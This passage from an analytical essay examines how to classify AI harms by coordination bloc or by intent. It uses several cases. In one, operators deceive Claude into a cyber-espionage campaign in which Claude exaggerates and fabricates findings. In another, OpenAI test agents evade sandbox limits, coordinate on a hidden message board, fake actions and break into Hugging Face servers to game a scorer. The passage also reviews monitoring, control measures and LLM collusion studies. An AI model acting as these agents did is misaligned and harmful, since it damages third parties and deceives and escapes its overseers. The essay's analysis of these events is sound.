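The operators and the Claude agents probably formed a bloc under the working definition, because the operators chose a course of action and the agents could carry it out. But the agents had no part in choosing the hostile aim, and on Anthropic's account the operators had deceived them about it. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who gets an innocent person to carry out a crime is as guilty as if he had done it himself. Claude is not a legal person, but the moral point seems much the same, and blaming all members of this bloc equally would be a serious mistake.

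"Misuse" describes this case well, since the operators wanted to spy and used Claude to do it. But the term draws attention away from Anthropic, which ran the system and could cut off the group's access. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but by then the operators had already broken into some targets. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a reasonable company would have noticed sooner.

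Several people have doubted Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, complained that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces that would let other organisations check for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, another security specialist, found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. The report also gives no evidence for linking the group to China. Anthropic first announced a peak rate of thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The company also has a commercial interest, since the report recommends that security teams use AI for defence.

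Anthropic acknowledges that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Claude's share of what the group achieved may therefore be smaller than its share of the work. But these doubts are mostly about how capable and independent Claude was and who employed the operators. If people chose the targets and lied about who they were, they had a hostile purpose whether Claude did 30 or 90 per cent of the work.

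Anthropic named no individuals. It banned the group's accounts as it identified them over ten days, notified affected organisations and the authorities, and improved its automated detection of cyberattacks.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately, without internet access. Some of them got around these limits and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

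OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

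The agents were well organised in some ways. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted these often delegated parts of the work to others. They developed conventions for pausing or vetoing a plan, and some signed their messages cryptographically so that others couldn't impersonate them. Agents with little of their computing budget left risked failing their own tests to gain information for the rest. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. They also got in one another's way, and OpenAI quotes one agent's complaint that another had ignored its requests to pause. Still, they could agree on a course of action and carry it out, so they were a bloc.

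Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. In August, Wijk and colleagues gave a different explanation. Many of the agents had been given tasks they could not complete as instructed. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes anyway, but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked.

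Wijk and colleagues had AI systems read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when most agents joined. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
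| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A chance to reset the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive in around 60 per cent of cases, and solutions or records in roughly 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and say they had no time to check the classifications carefully. In its account published the same day, OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver. It also reports that the attack was pointless because its own version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained a code.

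Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. In the small sample that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, no agent concluded that the attack was allowed. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few considered alerting a human, but none did. Some refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering.

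These records bear on whether the agents could deserve blame, which depends partly on whether their moral judgments affect what they do. Their ethical concerns rarely limited their behaviour, which might mean that the judgments were empty words. But a person who knows that something is wrong and does it anyway is usually more blameworthy, and the veto shows that an objection could sometimes change what the agents did. The evidence is too weak to decide between these readings, especially because the investigators had to rely on AI systems to read most of it.

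### Were OpenAI and its agents one bloc or two?

For some purposes, OpenAI and its agents were one bloc. OpenAI's staff built the models, chose the test and supplied the computers, and the agents pursued a distorted version of the goal OpenAI had given them, which was to pass the test. OpenAI also trains some agents to work together, and it believes the unauthorised communication grew out of that training.

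In the attack itself, OpenAI's staff and the agents look like two blocs. Nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack Hugging Face, and the agents evaded the staff's restrictions and broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. At least 96 of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contain actions that the agents had faked, though they were apparently testing ways to fool the scorer, not people.

Calling OpenAI and its agents one bloc can make the attack on Hugging Face look like an intentional crime by a company, which seems wrong. Someone might add together what the bloc's members knew, much as the jury could in the *Bank of New England* case, and conclude that OpenAI knew it was attacking an outside company without permission because its agents knew. But by OpenAI's account, its staff didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement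 before it knew who was responsible, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes its chief executive, Clément Delangue, as strongly believing that there was "no malicious intent" by OpenAI.

If we call OpenAI and the agents two blocs, OpenAI can look like another victim of the agents, which is also misleading. A zoo and its tiger are not a bloc, but we blame the zoo if a keeper leaves the gate open. OpenAI launched the agents and could have stopped the tests at any time.

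With either answer, the blame depends on what people at OpenAI knew or should have known before the attack. The number of blocs mainly affects whether we describe the wrong as something the company did or something it failed to control.

OpenAI admits that one of its teams noticed the agents' message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service they were using as a message board. The security team repaired and rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and the company restarted its tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled this didn't know the board existed or understand why it mattered. OpenAI wasn't running its existing systems for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests. It later found that the current version of these systems would have alerted security staff more than a day before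 the agents broke into Hugging Face. The tests also lacked protections that OpenAI gives its customers. In a later experiment, adding the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

This looks at least negligent, because a reasonable company would especially want monitoring during a test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards. It is harder to say whether anyone was reckless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs, which could be true whether or not anyone was reckless. If the team in May understood the danger and the leaders in July didn't, perhaps nobody who restarted the tests was reckless, and the main fault was how the company passed on warnings.

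### Official inquiries into OpenAI

The official inquiries are largely about this question. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he called it "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour, and asked for documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October. Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models.

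Hawley relied partly on the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, but MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* points out that the investigation didn't determine when OpenAI became aware of the agents' behaviour. Under its terms, the three researchers examined what the agents did and thought, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but not the earlier signs in training or how OpenAI responded to them. The public therefore still depends mostly on OpenAI to learn what the people involved knew, although it has an independent account of what the agents knew.

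California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance because it misled the public and endangered it by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue AI systems run amok" and calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. If the attack was predictable, OpenAI was at least negligent, and if its managers actually predicted it and carried on, they were reckless.

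OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls the incident a complete mistake in Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), but rejects the state's description of it. He argues that some risks appear only when a system is used in real conditions, so companies have to release systems gradually to learn how to make them safe. This is a reasonable defence of gradual release, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI left its monitors off in an internal test.

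Since July, OpenAI has locked away the research model and paused some of its training. It now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in any test where the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents.

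### The four cases side by side

Neither sorting would have predicted who had to answer for these harms. In each of the first two cases, the courts convicted an individual, but neither the fund company nor Uber faced criminal charges. So far the inquiries into the Hugging Face attack have focused on the company, perhaps because no human was as close to the harm as Vasquez was.

| Case | Who has had to answer for it | Sorted by bloc | Where that misleads | Sorted by kind of harm | Where that misleads |
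|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Sarao, for manipulation | No single bloc | Leaves out a deliberate fraud | Structural harm, with some misuse | "Structural" hides Sarao, and "misuse" exaggerates his part |
| Uber crash | Vasquez; Uber settled with the family | One bloc | Puts the manager who gave a warning with those who received it | Accident | Doesn't reveal whether managers ignored a known danger |
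| GTG-1002 | Nobody by name | One bloc, if Claude counts as a member | Puts the deceivers with the AI they deceived | Misuse | Draws attention away from Anthropic's safeguards |
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI, in a pending lawsuit and a Senate inquiry | Two blocs | Makes OpenAI look like a bystander | Accident | Hides the agents' awareness that they were out of bounds, and the warnings in May |

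## Which remedies fit which risks

People also sort risks to help them choose a remedy. The older categories suggest taking the means away from malicious people, making systems more reliable, or changing the rules everyone works under. A bloc label suggests agreements and monitoring instead. The label leaves out intent, which matters in practice only to the extent that these remedies work differently on intended and unintended harms.

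### Access controls

Access controls limit who can use a system and what they can get it to do. A company might check its customers' identities, refuse certain requests, or close the accounts of people who abuse the system. These measures make deliberate harm slower and more expensive, or force the person attempting it to find another tool. They do little to prevent honest mistakes, because the people who make them usually have permission to use the system.

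A recent example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported that researchers had found it producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour. On 9 January 2026, xAI restricted image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers. A news story carried by LexisNexis (2026) described a noticeable decline in explicit deepfakes afterwards. This is some evidence that the restriction worked, but some users may have gone elsewhere. The separate Grok app still made images for non-subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

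A fee is also a poor filter for intent, since it keeps out people with harmless requests and lets in a harasser who is willing to pay. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that xAI announced a different control the following week, which would stop all X users, paying or not, from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This control fits the harm better because it depends on what the user asks for. However, The Washington Times (2026) mentioned multiple reports that it wasn't yet working.

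Access controls also need an operator who doesn't want the harm. In the ordered blackout, the executives who want the region to go dark also decide who may instruct the routing agents, so a password won't stop them. A software supplier could make the agents refuse, or a regulator could require a second approval from outside the company. Knowing the bloc helps here because it shows who is far enough outside it to be trusted with the control.

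### Reliability engineering

Reliability engineers look for ways a system can fail, make each failure less likely, and limit the damage from those that still happen. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a simple measure called structured handoffs. Suppose a contractor asks a company's chatbot to book a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose, without mentioning a departure airport or a class of seat. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

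With a structured handoff, the chatbot has to fill in a form with a field for each detail. The booking agent finds two empty fields and asks about them before it buys anything.

Reid and colleagues consider structured handoffs one of the most valuable technical investments a company can make in this area. They mainly cite evidence of how common the underlying problem is. In one study, about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents. In another, a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. This suggests that early checks are very useful, but the evidence doesn't measure how many failures structured handoffs prevent. Some individual fixes have better figures, such as the emergency brake Volvo tested in its simulations of the Uber crash.

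Reliability work would probably have prevented the blackout caused by neglect. The company could have programmed its agents not to send extra power through any line with an overdue inspection. Reliability work is much less useful against executives who want a blackout, since it would make the agents better at carrying out their instructions.

### Institutional reform

Institutional reform changes the rules or incentives that many people face at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that legislatures, agencies and courts can do this within a country through regulation and liability, and that the biggest obstacle is usually regulators' lack of resources and expertise. Reform is harder between countries because no legitimate authority stands above them. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and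 gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. A country in this position may build a weapon even if it knows the weapon is prone to accidents.

The recent American laws on pricing software are real reforms of this kind, but they are too new to show much. The nearest thing to a test is a simulated market. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had language models run two firms that could each make two products. In every round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could compete over both products, or they could divide the market so that each had one product mostly to itself. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions:

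- In the first, there were no rules against collusion.
- In the second, each model's instructions included a written ban on collusion.
- In the third, there were public rules with penalties. A program checked the market data for signs that the firms had divided the market. It could give a firm a warning, then a fine, then a suspension, and the firm could work its way back to good standing.

Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of the runs without rules and 5.6 per cent of the runs with penalties. The average level of collusion, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written ban made no reliable difference.

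Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the idea behind the penalties with an inequality. Let Δπ be the extra profit a firm makes in each round by colluding, p the chance that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty, and S what the penalty then costs the firm. Penalties should be enough to deter collusion if

p × S ≥ Δπ.

In an earlier experiment that the researchers set out to replicate, for example, each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival has the opposite costs. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total output. If the firms compete, each makes about 46.7 units of its cheaper product and 26.7 of the other, and earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, it sells 60 units at a price of 70 and earns 1,800. Each firm therefore gains about 356 a round by dividing the market. If collusion leads to a penalty half the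 time, the penalty has to be at least about 711 to cancel that gain. A written ban with no penalty leaves S at zero.

The inequality doesn't include motive, so the people who set the penalty don't have to find out what a firm wanted. This helps when intent is hard to establish.

The experiment may overstate how well such rules would work. The program penalized much the same signs of a divided market that the researchers used to measure collusion, so the firms may partly have learned to avoid those signs rather than to stop colluding. The experiment also used small models from 2025, such as GPT-5 Mini. The simulated firms couldn't move to another country or lobby to weaken the rules, as real firms often can.

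### What a bloc label recommends

An investigator who sorts risks by bloc would ask who has to agree to a remedy. Reid and colleagues come close to this by dividing systems of AI agents into three tiers, based on how much governance the agents share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can fix problems on its own. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, so some remedies need the others' cooperation. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. An organisation can change tier without doing anything if a customer starts sending an AI agent to talk to the organisation's own.

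Agreements between blocs can cover something as basic as what the fields in a form mean. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer's agent sends a supplier's agent an order for coffee with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer wants 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier prepares 18 crates for 3 July, even though both agents used the same form. Agreements can also require joint tests and specify how to settle disputes. Reid and colleagues describe a real example of cooperation, a 2025 trial by Swift, the international banking network, in which 13 banks improved their detection of fraud by sharing patterns without sharing customers' data.

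Other remedies limit which combinations can form. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) sorts the tools people use against collusion into five groups: sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. Some of these make it harder for a bloc to form. For example, an auction can restrict the signals bidders send one another, and an agency can rotate its staff so that buyers don't get too close to suppliers. A similar rule for AI agents might stop competitors' pricing agents from pooling private data.

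But many combinations are useful. The connections that let grid agents cause a blackout together may also let them prevent one. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation as an open problem. Knowing the purpose often helps, since banks that share data to catch fraud may communicate in much the same way as banks that do so to fix their fees.

Knowledge also matters for leniency programmes, which typically offer a lower penalty to the first member of a cartel that confesses. The offer can lead an executive who fixed prices by telephone to report the others, but the owner of a pricing program that learned by itself to keep prices high may not know there is anything to confess.

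The value of monitoring interactions depends less on intent. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* concentrates on behaviour that nobody could deduce from a system's parts separately, which tests of single agents will miss. Reid and colleagues add that each organisation's logs normally stop at its own boundary, so a failure that crosses several organisations may leave no complete record. Shared logs and reliable identities for agents would help reconstruct a failure whether or not it was deliberate.

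Reid and colleagues exclude cases where a human does not follow the agreed rules. This is a sensible limit for a report about interactions between agents, but it leaves out a power company that signs an agreement to protect the grid and then orders a blackout. Its partners would need a way to detect and punish the breach, and they would probably want to know whether it was deliberate before they trusted the company again.

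### An invented example with 60 harms

An example with invented figures shows how ignoring intent can mean preventing fewer harms. Suppose one kind of bloc will cause 60 harms, 30 of them intended. Access controls prevent 80 per cent of intended harms and 10 per cent of unintended ones. Reliability work prevents 10 per cent of intended harms and 70 per cent of unintended ones.

| Choice of remedy | Intended harms prevented | Unintended harms prevented | Total |
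|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls for all 60 | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| Reliability work for all 60 | 3 | 21 | 24 |
| Access controls for intended harms, reliability work for the rest | 24 | 21 | 45 |
| A third remedy for all 60 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 39 |

Someone who knows only the bloc has no reason to treat any of the 60 harms differently. If she must choose between access controls and reliability work, she can prevent at most 27. If she also knows which harms are intended, she can prevent 45, so ignoring intent results in 18 more harms.

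Suppose a third remedy, perhaps an agreement with penalties, prevents 65 per cent of both kinds of harm. It would prevent 39 harms without anyone having to ask about intent, and the loss would shrink from 18 to 6. The loss also shrinks if nearly all the harms are of one kind. If 57 of the 60 were intended, access controls alone would prevent 45.9 and matching would prevent 47.7.

Matching also requires people to judge intent correctly. If they misjudge the same share e of both kinds of harm, matching prevents 45 − 39e. With one mistake in ten, this is 41.1, which is still better than the third remedy. If they are wrong more than about 15 per cent of the time, using the third remedy for everything works better. But matching still does better than access controls alone until they are wrong about 46 per cent of the time.

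An alternative is to use both access controls and reliability work on every risk. If the two work independently, together they prevent 82 per cent of the intended harms and 73 per cent of the unintended ones, or 46.5 harms in total. This is slightly better than matching remedies to intent, but it takes twice as many measures. Intent is therefore most useful for choosing remedies when people can't apply both to every risk.

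The example also assumes that people can treat intended and unintended harms separately before any of them happen, which they usually can't. A power company has to protect the same grid against sabotage and forgotten inspections, and it can learn in advance, at most, roughly how common each is. That would still help it divide its budget between guards and inspectors.

### Processes that continue whoever takes part

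A remedy aimed at one actor sometimes does little, whatever that actor intends. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to continue no matter which people or systems carry out the steps. One example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Someone who wants to keep one person away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else.

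Critch's main example is an early version of the story in which a network of automated companies uses up the resources that humans need. In one variant, software replaces managers first, and in another, engineers. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand more detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract more of the companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Humans die out in every variant because competition keeps rewarding faster production, and correcting one company, or even one government, only changes who takes the next step.

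These stories all end the same way because Critch wrote them that way. One reader objected that the stories assume a large part of the economy will always make the most efficient change, even though big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may resist. Another thought that the most important problems do involve agency and that the post distracts from them.

Critch's point also holds in less dramatic cases. In the earlier example of a dozen power companies that each cut spare capacity, one company that restored its own would barely reduce the chance of a blackout. All twelve together would reduce it 200 times as much, for only twelve times the money. Finding out that the companies have no way to decide together would suggest this remedy, because it shows what they need to create, whereas finding out that nobody intended a blackout would not.

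This is the best argument for sorting by blocs, but Critch thinks that focusing on actors and focusing on processes lead to different remedies, and that both are valuable and arguably necessary. For the automated companies, a remedy focused on actors would give every agent a strong preference against pushing humans aside. A remedy focused on the process would reduce the pressure to compete and give companies better ways to cooperate. Critch acknowledges that more work is needed to determine how much competitive pressure is tolerable.

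Critch makes a similar point with a story about two countries that deter each other by threatening total annihilation. One country's warning system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. It makes little difference whether machines or people following standing instructions launch the weapons. One can call the war an accident, and more accurate warning systems would make it less likely. But the threats were also a cause, so a way for the countries to step back from a crisis would help too. Critch concludes that an event can be both an accident and the result of a harmful process.

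The two kinds of remedy can also depend on each other. If a company can't control its AI agents, its rivals have little reason to trust its promise that the agents will behave. If using its safest agents would put a company out of business, it may not use them until its rivals agree to do the same. Neither remedy does much about people who refuse to take part, such as the spies in the GTG-1002 case, who would presumably ignore any agreement between AI companies.

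### Seven dimensions at once

A classification could record both intent and coordination blocs. Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions and lists measures that suit particular positions on those dimensions.

| Dimension | Possible answers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional | Identity checks on customers for intentional harm, analysis of failures for unintentional harm |
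| Competency | The AI succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both | Ways to observe what AI agents are doing |
| Polarity | One agent or several | Maps of how agents interact |
| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or one with feedback and cascades | Safety analysis of the whole system |
| Reach | Harm mostly to those involved, or also to outsiders | Assessments of an algorithm's wider impact |
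| Order | A direct effect or a knock-on effect | Evaluation in real-world conditions |

Six of the dimensions have two possible answers and one has three, which makes 15 answers and 192 (2⁶ × 3) combinations. Chin attaches measures to individual answers, so each combination doesn't need its own plan. Three of the answers (a single agent, harm to those involved and a direct effect) have no special measures. Someone dealing with deliberate harm by several agents would use the measures for both intentional harm and several agents, and so would check customers' identities and map the agents' interactions.

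This is a practical way to keep both kinds of information, but some combinations need their own remedy. Leniency for the first to confess, for example, makes sense when several parties have knowingly acted together. Chin doesn't list it among the measures for intentional harm or for several agents, and neither intent nor the involvement of several agents would by itself suggest it.

Answering all seven questions can also be difficult. Chin applies the scheme to six catastrophic risks, and nine of the 42 answers are "variable". For a gradual loss of control over AI, the text lists competency as variable but the summary table lists it as competent. Chin also classifies chemical, biological and nuclear attacks as harming mostly those involved, which seems odd because a biological weapon could start a pandemic.

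Even seven dimensions don't separate some risks that need very different defences. A biological attack and a cyberattack get the same seven answers if a human carries out both, but vaccines can help only against the biological attack. To address this, Chin also traces, step by step, how each risk could lead to harm and marks where someone could intervene. For a biological attack, the interventions might include limiting what a design tool can do or preparing for a pandemic.

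Each added question also makes a coding error more likely. If a coder answers each question correctly nine times in ten, and the errors are independent, she gets all seven right only 48 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for two questions. There may also be too few cases to learn from. The 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues coded would average about 47 for each of the 192 combinations, and many combinations would probably be empty.

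The full scheme is therefore better for thinking through one scenario in detail than for comparing thousands of incidents. Most decisions only require asking the questions whose answers would change the remedy. For the dozen power companies, the first question is whether anyone can decide for all of them. The seven questions are not enough for the company that forgot its inspection, because someone still has to find out why nobody checked the line.
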